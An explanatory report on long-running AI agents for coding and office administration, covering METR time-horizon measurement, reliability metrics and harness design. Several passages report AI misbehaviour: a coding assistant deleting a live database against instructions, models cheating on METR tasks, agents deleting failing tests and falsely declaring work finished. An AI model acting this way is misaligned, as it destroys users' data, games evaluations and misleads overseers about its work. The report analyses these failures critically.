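# Multi-day AI agents in coding and office administration: capability, reliability and economic effect, 2026 to 2027

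## What does it mean for an AI agent to work on a task for days?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools, sees the results and continues until it judges a task done. While a chatbot can explain how to chase an unpaid invoice, an agent can open the accounting system, find the invoice and email the customer. Programmers were the first to use agents heavily. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool use on the company's public interface, and no other field accounts for more than a few percent. The best-known products, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, edit files and run programs on a user's computer. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that do digital work, reports that both can now work on a job for several days if the software around them is set up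 for it.

An agent said to work "for days" may run for three days without stopping, finish in an afternoon what would take an engineer a week, or spend most of a week waiting for a manager to approve a purchase. The same phrase appears in news reports and product announcements for all of these, although they are evidence of quite different abilities.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an engineering article from OpenAI, describes the cycle that drives Codex. The software assembles a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions, a list of available tools and a description of the computer. The model responds with either a final message to the user or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the software runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt to the model. This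 repeats until the model produces a final message, and control returns to the user.

The model's own output therefore ends the work, and nothing in the basic loop checks that the work is right. *Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026), a guide for software developers, warns that models asked whether they have finished answer "yes" too often.

Engineers call the software around the model the harness. It gives the model its tools, stores its notes and restarts it when needed. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) uses "agent" to mean only the model and its prompting, while *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean the model and harness together. Either way, any test of an agent tests both the model and the harness. Chen and colleagues found repeated evidence in the literature that the same model finishes longer tasks in a better harness, so a result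 for one product may not hold for another built on the same model.

Every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can take into account at once, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). Each tool result makes the prompt longer, so an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill the window within a single request. Osmani expects that no planned window will be large enough to hold a 24-hour run. For multi-day work, the harness therefore has to shorten the history and keep notes and checkpoints outside the model.

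### Success, reliability and checking

An agent's success rate is the share of its attempts that meet the whole requirement of a task. Attempts are judged by their actual results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight: the attempt succeeds only if the reservation exists in the airline's database. Xu and colleagues distinguish four stages: the agent attempts an action, the application accepts it, the change takes effect, and someone confirms that the change meets the requirement. Acceptance by the application doesn't show that the requirement has been met, since an accounting program can accept an invoice with the wrong amount.

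*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows the concept of reliability from aviation and nuclear engineering and divides it into four properties. A reliable agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task, copes with small changes such as a reworded request, signals when it is likely to fail, and does limited harm when it does fail. The paper's example of serious harm is a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database against explicit instructions.

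The difference from the success rate shows up in their measure of consistency. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p*, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)², averaged over all tasks. Consider two agents that both succeed in half of their attempts. One always completes the same half of the tasks and always fails the rest, so *p* is 1 or 0 and its consistency is 1. The other has an even chance on every task, and its consistency is 0. An employer can use the first agent by giving it only the tasks it can do. With the second, somebody has to check everything. (An agent that always fails is also perfectly consistent, so the measure means little without the success rate beside it.)

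Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% success rate has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row (0.75³ ≈ 0.42). That unreliability is a problem for a company that sends the agent's output straight to customers, though a programmer who can discard a bad attempt may not mind.

The harm a failure does depends partly on whether anyone notices it. A verifiable task is one whose result a person or program can check quickly and automatically. Much coding qualifies, because a program either passes its tests or fails them. Verifiability helps AI developers as well as users. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) links recent gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful attempts. This method is hard to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

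Programming and office work both include some results that can be checked automatically and some that can't, though. A program can check whether an agent processed a refund, but a person or another model has to judge whether its letter to an angry customer has the right tone. Tests for code can also miss errors. Chen and colleagues cite research attributing a substantial share of reported successes on SWE-bench, a well-known set of programming tasks, to weak tests or to solutions that had leaked into the training data. A wrong result that passes as correct can cost more than a task that the agent visibly failed to finish.

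### Running time, human time and dependent steps

Running time is the clock time the agent itself spends on a task. It is easy to measure but a poor guide to difficulty, because a slow or confused agent runs longer than a good one. Wang and colleagues describe a test in which an agent had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where some code was, then copy the code and start a server. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited for an answer through 81 further turns. The run took 98 actions and 22 minutes, but only two of the actions changed anything outside the agent, and both were mistakes.

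Human time is how long a skilled person would need for the task, regardless of how long the agent takes. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, bases its time-horizon measurements on human time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated these measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's tasks require little background knowledge, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours. Somebody who already knows the project might need much less time.

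The number of dependent steps in a task is the length of the chain in which each step needs the results of earlier ones. Chen and colleagues treat this number as a property of the task, separate from how any agent performs. The distinction is necessary because failed attempts add operations, so an agent may take 80 operations to finish a task that requires 20. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) likewise argues that a simple job is still short even if an agent takes 50 actions on it because the agent keeps failing at one part.

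Two invented jobs, with round numbers, show how far these measures can differ. In the software job, an agent moves a company's application to a new database system, and each repair exposes the next fault. In the office job, an agent enters 1,000 supplier invoices into an accounting system. Both examples assume the agent works four times as fast as a person.

| | Database move | 1,000 invoices |
|---|---|---|
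| Human time | 40 hours | 50 hours (3 minutes each) |
| Running time, one agent | 10 hours | 12.5 hours |
| Running time, fifty agents at once | close to 10 hours | 15 minutes |
| Dependent steps | dozens of successive repairs | about five per invoice |

The invoices would take a person longer than the database move, but fifty copies of the agent could clear them in a quarter of an hour because no invoice depends on another. Extra copies would do little for the database move, where the fortieth repair depends on the thirty-nine before it. METR counts work as a single task only if it is a coherent unit that nobody can trivially split into independent pieces. By that definition, a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. An agent could solve them all and still be unable to keep a single piece of work on course for a day, let alone 1,000 hours.

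Errors also have different effects in the two jobs. If the agent enters each invoice correctly 99% of the time, the company should expect about ten wrong entries in 1,000, with the other 990 still usable. In the database move, a wrong decision early on can make all the later work that depends on it unusable.

The invoice job is still valuable because it replaces 50 hours of clerical labour, even though an agent that can manage only three-minute tasks could do it. Agents that cannot do long tasks may be able to do a large part of office administration, provided that they are accurate enough and the work splits into independent pieces. The pieces are often less independent than they seem. Two invoices may be duplicates, or the month's total may have to match the bank statement. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* distinguishes adding steps to a chain from bundling independent tasks together, but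 even its bundled tasks can need extra checks to confirm that work on one has not disturbed another.

Office work also involves delays that fall outside the three measures. Osmani mentions a sales sequence that takes a week, and describes systems that let an agent pause for hours, using no computing power, until a person approves an action. Xu and colleagues likewise distinguish how long an agent runs from how long it remains responsible for the result. An agent might be responsible for a quarter of a year for keeping an online service within its operating limits, but need only a short run each week. It must remember what it has promised and notice when circumstances change, but it doesn't need to sustain a long chain of reasoning.

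### What counts as complex coding and office administration

Complex coding is software work with many dependent steps, of the kind that would occupy a skilled programmer for hours or longer. Changing a single line on request falls outside it. Xu and colleagues, Osmani and Anthropic between them supply typical examples, some of which are small in easy cases and take days in hard ones:

- finding the cause of a reported fault in a large existing program, repairing it and running the tests
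- moving a database to a new system
- restoring a failing online service by changing its configuration or returning to an earlier version
- adding a complete feature to a product, or restructuring its code throughout
- building an operating-system kernel from its source code

Office administration is routine clerical work with records, forms, invoices, calendars, correspondence and spreadsheets. Most of these examples come from tests that Xu and colleagues survey:

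- creating a record or filling in a form with specified values
- scheduling a meeting and answering a routine email
- working out from payment records who should receive a reminder, and sending it
- revising a purchase order after the budget or the supplier's conditions change
- updating a workbook, and the report and slides that draw on it, when new figures arrive

Legal advice and investment analysis also produce documents and spreadsheets, but they are professional work and require a different kind of judgment. The last example on the list is close to professional work, but it remains clerical as long as the agent only copies new figures into the report and doesn't decide what they mean for the business.

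### Attended and unattended running

An agent runs unattended when nobody corrects it between the request and the delivery. Osmani, in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, calls this "management by exception", where agents take work from a queue and a person steps in only when something fails. An attended agent works with a person who approves its actions, answers its questions or corrects it.

At the start of 2026, users closely supervised Claude Code in most recorded use. Anthropic found that in interactive sessions, the agent worked for a median of about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The 99.9th percentile was more than 45 minutes, up from less than 25 minutes a few months earlier. New users let the agent act without individual approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users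 also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in, which seems plausible. The figures predate the models of late 2026 and show what users allowed the agents to do, which may be well short of what the agents could have done.

A multi-day result is weaker evidence of an agent's ability when a person supervises the work. Suppose an agent spends five days writing a program, and every evening an engineer reviews the work, corrects the mistakes and sets the next day's goal. This shows that the agent can stay on course for about a day at a time. Delivering the same program after five days alone is much harder, because a mistake on the first day can spread through all the later work. Any estimate of savings from the supervised run also has to subtract the cost of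 the engineer's time.

An agent may need a person's approval without needing correction. If company rules require a manager to sign each purchase order, a clerk would need the signature too, so an agent that pauses for it is still doing the clerk's whole job. It is no longer doing the whole job if the manager has to find and fix its errors before signing.

Whether agents change the economics of software and office work therefore depends on what they can finish and how often they must finish it correctly before companies can stop checking most of the results.

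## How long a task can agents finish, and how is that measured?

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent has a given chance of completing, usually 50% or 80%. METR estimates that the 50% horizon of the best public models rose from about four minutes in March 2023 to about twelve hours in February 2026. Press reports of METR's November 2026 update put it at about a working week. The evidence for rapid growth is strong, but the estimate for any one model is much less certain, because METR has few very long tasks and has had to estimate how long most of them would take a person.

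### How METR calculates a time horizon

Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) to express the ability of AI systems in terms of what people can do. A score of 60% on a set of programming problems means little to somebody who hasn't seen them, but most managers have some idea of what an engineer can do in two hours.

The method starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has written instructions, a place to submit the solution and a program that scores it. Typical instructions are "implement this function" and "train this classifier" (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the two Berkeley statisticians reanalysed METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 models. The longest tasks would take a person about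 30 hours.

METR then pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR says they average about five years of relevant experience. Typically about four people attempt a task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives a very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. (For times of one, two and eight hours, the geometric mean is about 2.5 hours and the ordinary average about 3.7.) Where METR has no usable measurements, such as when too few people succeeded, it uses an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian put the share of such tasks at 29%.

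To test an agent, METR first tries the new model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a suitable harness and fixes faults unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the agent six times on each task in a larger set, within a limit on time and tokens. Automated checks and human reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated, and the reviewers correct the scores. The process takes at least a week or two per model.

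The last step is to fit a curve to the results. If *p* is the agent's probability of success on a task with human time *t*, METR's formula is

log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = α − β log₂ *t*

The fraction on the left is the odds of success. At a 50% success rate, the odds are 1 and their natural logarithm is 0. At 80%, the odds are 4 and the logarithm is about 1.39. On the right, α rises with the agent's ability, and β sets how fast its chances fall as tasks get longer. Setting the left side to 0 and solving for *t* gives the 50% horizon, 2^(α/β). Setting it to 1.39 gives the 80% horizon, 2^((α − 1.39)/β), which is always shorter.

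Under the formula, a hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.46 has an 80% chance of completing a 90-minute task, a 72% chance on a three-hour task and a 31% chance on a 40-hour task, which would take a person a working week. The 80% horizon, here 90 minutes, is very sensitive to the slope, β. With the same 50% horizon, it would be about 46 minutes if β were 0.35 and nearly two and a half hours if β were 0.6.

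Among tasks of a given length, an agent's success depends partly on the task and partly on chance. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across all the data, Nguyen and Fithian also found that every run by the same model on the same task had the same result in 83% of cases, whereas METR's curve would predict about 60% if the runs were independent. Agents are therefore more consistent than their overall success rates suggest, but the time a task takes a person isn't enough to identify which tasks an agent always gets right.

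### The results from 2023 to early 2026

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, added 73 tasks to the set used in the first paper and removed 15, raising the total from 170 to 228. It also revised the definition or the human completion time of 53 others. Some of the old tasks had been confusing or easy to cheat on.

The table shows the 50% horizons of several models, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. METR calculates the intervals by repeatedly resampling the tasks and runs at random and refitting the curve each time. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR.

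| Model | Released | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 min (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 min (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min (28–94) | 60 min (32–106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1.6 h (0.8–2.8) | 2.0 h (1.2–3.4) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 h (1.1–4.7) | 3.6 h (2.0–8.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 h (1.8–21) | 5.3 h (2.8–12) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | not measured | about 12 h (5.3–66) |

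The intervals are wide, but the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is still more than 45 times the upper end for GPT-4.

The horizon's doubling time depends on the period and the tasks used to measure it. The original data showed a doubling about every seven months (196 days) from 2019 to 2025. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 131 days on the new tasks (interval 107 to 161) and 165 days on the old ones. For models released since 2024, it was 89 days on the new tasks. Doubling every 196 days multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 a year, compared with about 7 for 131 days and about 17 for 89 days. Newsroom America attributes a four-month doubling to METR's original chart, but that figure is close to the later estimate for models since 2023.

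Some of the apparent acceleration came from the change in tasks. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, and admits that it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

METR also changed the software it uses to run its tests, which shifted the results for some models. On the same old tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes and o3's fell from 94 to 78. All the changes fell within the confidence intervals, and METR attributes only a small share of the revisions to the new software. Still, a difference of a third between two products built on similar models may be due more to the harness or chance variation between runs than to the models.

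By early 2026 the tasks were becoming too easy to measure the best models well. Cotra calls the test nearly saturated and doesn't take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

### Do the newest models reach a working week?

METR responded with a new set of tasks, which Kinniment and colleagues introduced on 20 November 2026. The set includes far longer tasks than the old one and more open-ended work. The best-known result became public through the technology news site The Information. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays the site's report that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The article also gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

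The claim fits the earlier measurements. The horizon would grow from 12 hours in February 2026 to 40 hours in August if it doubled every 3.6 months. That doubling time is about 110 days, which means tenfold growth in a year. It is shorter than METR's central estimate of 131 days for models since 2023, but inside the estimate's confidence interval, so it is weak evidence that progress has sped up.

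"Can finish" is too strong for the work-week figure, for which Faisal gives neither a success rate nor a confidence interval. If it is a 50% horizon, as METR's headline figures usually are, the models fail about half of the tasks of that length. With the same slope as the invented agent above, a 40-hour horizon at 50% would correspond to about five hours at 80%. Faisal also reports that most of the human times in the new set are estimates of how long a person would need, rather than measured times. The interval for Opus 4.6 already extended to 66 hours, so a central estimate of 40 hours for a later model doesn't on its own prove a large improvement.

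Other tests also suggest that models kept improving on work that a program can check. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before release and called it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. METR based that judgment mainly on information from Anthropic and on the model's performance in a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It did not express the improvement in hours. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of the tests, although METR approved the final text.

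A working week is therefore a reasonable estimate of the best models' 50% horizon in late 2026, but only on well-specified software tasks that a program can score. It is a poor guide to how much work a company could hand over without checking.

### How much cheating can change the result

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a model's measured horizon can depend on the scoring rules. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits faults in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic harness. METR then calculated the model's 50% horizon in three ways.

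| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

The highest of the three results is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference equal to more than 16 months of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months. The results differ so much because the point where the curve crosses 50% depends mostly on the long tasks, and there are few of them. Once METR discards the cheating attempts, it has no data for several informative long tasks. The remaining runs constrain the estimate so weakly that its upper limit is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

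The first rule is the sensible one for an employer, because an agent that gets a high score by cheating hasn't done the work. But the lowest figure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to complete some of those tasks without cheating. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI shared that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly more capable than the best existing models.

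All published horizons have this weakness to some degree. Any cheating that reviewers miss counts as success, so a model that cheats more skilfully could get a longer horizon. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat. Two models with similar horizons may therefore have quite different amounts of detected cheating.

### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

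*Time Horizon 1.1* contains 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, up from 14 in the original set. METR had measured human times for only five of them, one fewer than before. Timing four attempts at a 30-hour task takes up to three weeks of professional work, and some of the attempts may fail.

Adding tasks temporarily narrowed the uncertainty. The upper limit for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the central estimate with the original set and 2.3 times with the larger one. For Opus 4.6, however, the upper limit was again more than five times the central estimate. If an agent succeeds at nearly all the tasks, the results show only that its horizon is near or beyond the length of the longest ones.

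METR's standard calculation also treats the human times as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included the uncertainty in those times, which widened the confidence intervals of the horizons by 14%. A larger problem is that METR averages only the successful human attempts. If two engineers finish a task in three hours and two others give up, the recorded time is three hours, although a typical engineer would evidently need longer. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

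A systematic error in these timings could matter more. If the people METR timed were all unusually fast or slow, by about as much as individuals typically differ, the horizons would shift up or down by a factor of 2.3. The true horizon behind a 12-hour estimate could then be between about 5 and 28 hours.

METR times people who are new to the project, and it expects this to cause an error in the opposite direction to the one from failed attempts. For a company deciding whether to replace an experienced engineer's work, METR's horizons may therefore be too long, though they may be about right or too short for one that would otherwise hire a freelancer.

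The trend is much more robust than the individual horizons. In every variation that ErnestScribbler tried, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. This makes sense because if all the human times are too short by the same factor, all the horizons are too short by that factor too, and the doubling time stays the same.

An error that grows with the length of the task would be more serious. ErnestScribbler suspects that METR may have assigned stronger engineers to harder tasks, and has asked for the data needed to test this. If it did, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short relative to those for short tasks, and actual progress would be faster than the chart shows. Estimated times could also cause an error, in either direction, if experts systematically misjudge week-long projects.

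Results at 80% are less certain than those at 50%, because they depend on the slope of the curve as well as its midpoint. Jonas Moss, whom Nguyen and Fithian cite, argued in February 2026 that METR's 80% horizons were off by an order of magnitude and that the data can't distinguish between different growth paths. METR says that an exponential trend fit its March 2025 data much better than a linear or hyperbolic one, and that it has seen no sign of growth slowing. That is a good argument about past growth, but it doesn't settle which path the horizon is on now. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, which would require many more very short tasks.

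### Does twice the time mean the same increase in difficulty?

In METR's formula, each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an agent by the same amount, whether from one minute to two or from ten hours to twenty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption by replacing the formula's straight line with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces. They required only that difficulty never fall as human time rises, and fitted one curve for all 26 models.

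The curve was close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. Tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI on average. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although METR's chart shows both as a tenfold increase. A model with a 15-minute horizon may be only slightly better than one with a 4-minute horizon.

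To check that the flexible curve wasn't fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups. They fitted the curve to four groups at a time and predicted the results for the fifth. They also built a second version, which allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty and repeated runs to resemble one another. On all twelve measures of accuracy, both versions predicted better than the METR formula they used for comparison, although the advantage was small for most individual models.

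In a March 2026 research note, Alexander Barry at METR had already tried a formula in which all models share the same slope, and it predicted better than the original formula. Nguyen and Fithian adopted it as their baseline. Barry also tried flexible curves without success. Nguyen and Fithian think this was probably because he used a separate curve for each model, which left too little data per curve.

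The new analysis changes little for recent models, and the old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest ones. Most of the improvement is for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, such as those of the GPT-4 era, and some of the new estimates for these models fall outside METR's confidence intervals. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. When they rescaled their own ability scores, which don't depend on converting difficulty back into hours, the scores matched METR's horizons almost exactly (*R*² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). METR's chart therefore seems to show accurately how fast ability has grown, even where the hours on its axis are misleading.

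Their warning about longer tasks matters more for the work-week claim. The tasks they analysed stop at about 30 hours, and the straight line may not continue beyond that. If there were another flat stretch, for instance between one day and one week, a model could jump from a one-day to a one-week horizon with only a small gain in ability. If the line became steeper instead, progress could appear to stall while models continued to improve. The November tasks can help settle this only if METR's estimates of how long they take humans are good.

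### Do the results apply to other kinds of work?

The time a task takes a person predicts an agent's success well on METR's software tasks as a whole, but less well elsewhere. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study that found only a low correlation between the two on video-understanding tasks. They also cite Matthias Mertens and colleagues, who found that human time predicted success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. This makes it hard to apply time horizons to office administration. A clerk might need an hour to retype a long table and two minutes to notice that a customer is referring to last year's contract, but the second task could easily be harder for an agent.

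METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from different starting levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. If the horizon for software is 12 hours, a field with a horizon 100 times shorter would be at about seven minutes.

Even within software, METR's tasks are cleaner than most paid work. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and criteria a program can check, while an employee often has to ask colleagues what they want. The original study found that agents did worse on messier tasks. METR later found that their performance dropped substantially when it assessed the results as a whole and not just by an automatic score. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that extrapolations of METR's chart give far longer horizons than the data OpenAI and Google have published on their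 own internal tasks.

The November 2026 update includes a few tasks that depend on judgment, chosen for their relevance to automating AI research. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The second task was probably Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a collection of rated arguments. METR (2026) also used it as one of five tasks to assess Claude Opus 5.5 before its release.

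Press accounts of the test-design task appear to conflict. Newsroom America, which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, writes that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, but also that newer models such as Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Faisal reports both findings, but a one-line description of the article states that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work.

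The most likely explanation is that METR assessed both whether a model's designs met a set standard and whether it would actually use any of them. Opus 5.5 narrowly met the standard, but METR would not use any of the designs. If so, the description of Faisal's article is wrong about Opus 5.5, but the finding that no design was useful still stands. Usefulness matters more to a company paying for finished work.

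A rise from clearly below the standard to borderline above it in a year is real progress, but it can't be converted into a doubling time. The ratings have no unit like hours, and there are too few judgment tasks to fit a reliable trend. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers who worked on the update, expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

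## How does an agent stay on one task for days?

An agent that works for days does so in many short stretches. Its specification, plan and notes are in files outside the context window, and the harness gives the model what it needs for the next stretch. On larger jobs, several agents divide the work and check one another's results. Harness design makes a big difference. In one matched test, a better harness raised the same model's success rate from 52% to 81%. The largest published runs have been mathematical proofs, which suit agents unusually well because a computer can check every step.

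### A 25-hour run from start to finish

In *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, Choi (2026), who works at OpenAI, describes giving Codex an empty project and asking it to build a design tool in which several people can draw and edit layouts together. Codex worked for about 25 hours without interruption, used about 13 million tokens and wrote about 30,000 lines of code.

Four text files kept the agent on task. One of them, the specification, listed the goals, the things the tool should not do, fixed requirements such as speed, and the checks the finished product had to pass. Without a specification, an agent can spend a day building something nobody asked for. Osmani considers written completion criteria the most useful precaution in a long run because they stop the agent from quietly changing what counts as finished partway through.

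The plan divided the job into milestones, each small enough to finish in one pass and each with its own checks. If a check failed, Codex had to fix the fault before moving on, so that later work didn't depend on a broken part. The plan also recorded design decisions, which kept Codex from switching back and forth between approaches. A file of working instructions required Codex to keep each change small and add nothing outside the plan. A status file recorded what worked, what came next and which faults remained. Choi could leave for hours and still find out what had happened, and Codex could reread the file when the earlier work was no longer in its context.

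Programmers usually keep such a project in Git, a version-control system that stores every saved change. If a repair makes things worse, the agent can return to the last version that passed its tests.

Choi calls the finished tool real and testable, but "not perfect or production-ready". The only other evidence of its quality comes from checks that Codex ran on its own code.

### When the context window fills or the computer crashes

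Models get worse at using their context window well before it is full, a problem engineers call context rot. The harness can have the model summarise its history and continue from the summary, or it can end the session and start a new one from a handoff file. Each round of summarising loses more detail, so after many rounds the agent may be pursuing a slightly different goal. According to Osmani, Anthropic found that summarising wasn't enough for very long jobs and added full restarts.

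Agents can still work for more than a week by summarising their earlier work. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (Han, 2026) describes FormaTheoria, a system for computer-checked mathematics from a team mostly at Tsinghua University. Its longest single run lasted 9.17 days and went through hundreds of summaries. The system also keeps a map of the whole proof outside the model, including failed routes, so that the agents don't retry them. A good external record probably matters more than whether an agent summarises or restarts.

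One of Anthropic's harnesses for building web applications works by repeatedly restarting a coding agent. Before that, another agent expands the user's request into a list of features and writes a start-up script. Each time the coding agent starts, it works on one feature, runs the tests, leaves a note and saves its changes. Its instructions forbid it to remove or edit tests, because agents often delete a failing test rather than fix the problem.

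To survive a crash, the harness needs a log of every model output, tool call and result, stored on a different machine from the one doing the work. A replacement machine can read the log and continue. Osmani gives the example of an agent that processes 200 documents in four hours and hits an error on the next one. Without a saved checkpoint, it has to start again. In office work, an agent that restarts halfway through 1,000 invoices without a record of which ones it has entered may enter some of them twice.

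Agents also stop too soon. Programmers have a simple remedy called the Ralph loop, a script that restarts the agent whenever it claims to have finished and asks whether it really has. The problem has persisted through several generations of models. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide to its newest public model, still has advice for when the model ends its turn before the work is done.

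### How much a better harness helps

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LongHorizon-Harness*, tested what happens when the agent doing the work no longer decides whether it is finished. Their harness, developed at Alibaba and published in August, divides the job among three roles:

- The manager keeps a record of what the task requires and what is complete, and sets the next small subtask. It has no access to the computer.
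- The executor carries out the subtask, starting with an empty context window and a limit of 30 minutes.
- The auditor inspects the files or the screen and reports what actually changed. It cannot alter anything.

The manager marks a requirement complete only if the auditor's evidence supports it. The harness discards the executor's history after each round and repeats the cycle up to 25 times.

| Test | Model | Success, ordinary setup | Success, new harness | Change in tokens |
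|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench, 114 tasks that mix screen and command-line work | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 51.8% | 80.7% | 2.3 times as many |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, command-line tasks | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 69.7% | 77.2% | 24% fewer |
| OSWorld 2.0, 108 desktop tasks | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 8.3% | 3.6 times as many (output only) |
| OSWorld 2.0, 34 of the tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.6% | 35.3% | – |

WeaveBench provides the best evidence, because the model and the software that executed its actions were the same in both conditions. The number of failed tasks fell from 55 to 22. The new harness also used more than twice as many tokens, so some of the gain may come from extra computation. Extra computation can't be the whole explanation, since on Terminal-Bench the success rate rose while token use fell. The OSWorld results are harder to interpret because the ordinary agents could take only one screen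 action at a time, whereas the new harness could also use the command line. Even with that advantage, Qwen failed more than 90% of the tasks.

Individual runs show where the gains came from. In one, the agent had to apply heading styles in a document through the menus of LibreOffice, an office suite. The ordinary agent edited the underlying file directly, stopped when the headings looked right and scored zero. With the new harness, the agent used the menus, the auditor confirmed the style of all 15 headings, and the score was 0.89 out of 1. In another run, the ordinary agent returned to the same frozen dialog box for more than 400 steps. The new harness recorded the failure and directed later executors to get the missing evidence another way.

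The gains were smaller when the obstacle was a single hard step, such as a piece of mathematics. An auditor can catch a wrong answer but can't give the model a skill it lacks.

The auditor, which checks the work, used between 19% and 38% of the tokens, compared with 2% to 8% for the manager. With a stronger model, the new harness can still reduce total token use. On 17 game tasks, it cut Opus's average from 16.5 million tokens to 11.1 million, but raised Qwen's from 10.7 million to 34.3 million because Qwen needed more rounds of repair. Even so, Qwen in the new harness scored higher on those tasks than Opus in the ordinary one (0.733 against 0.680), so a company choosing an agent may gain as much from a better harness as from a better model.

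### Teams of agents

Several agents can finish a job sooner than one if the work can be split into parts. In software, each agent normally works on its own copy of the code, and Git merges the finished changes. But Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that teams of agents typically use three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent on an equivalent task, because the agents read the same background material, message one another and summarise their work for the next agent.

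Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, went through three designs for the long-running system behind its experiment in building a web browser. In the first, agents with equal status wrote to shared files and locked them while they worked. The locks caused delays, and the agents avoided risky changes and made little progress. In the second, agents could edit freely, and the system used optimistic concurrency control to handle conflicting changes. This removed the delays, but the agents still coordinated badly. The third design is a hierarchy in which planners study the code and create tasks, workers each carry out a task without talking to other workers, and judges decide whether a round is finished. Osmani reports that Cursor thinks this solved most of the problem. Osmani and Choi give no running time, cost or check for the browser itself, so their accounts are more useful for learning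 how to organise agents than for judging what the agents built.

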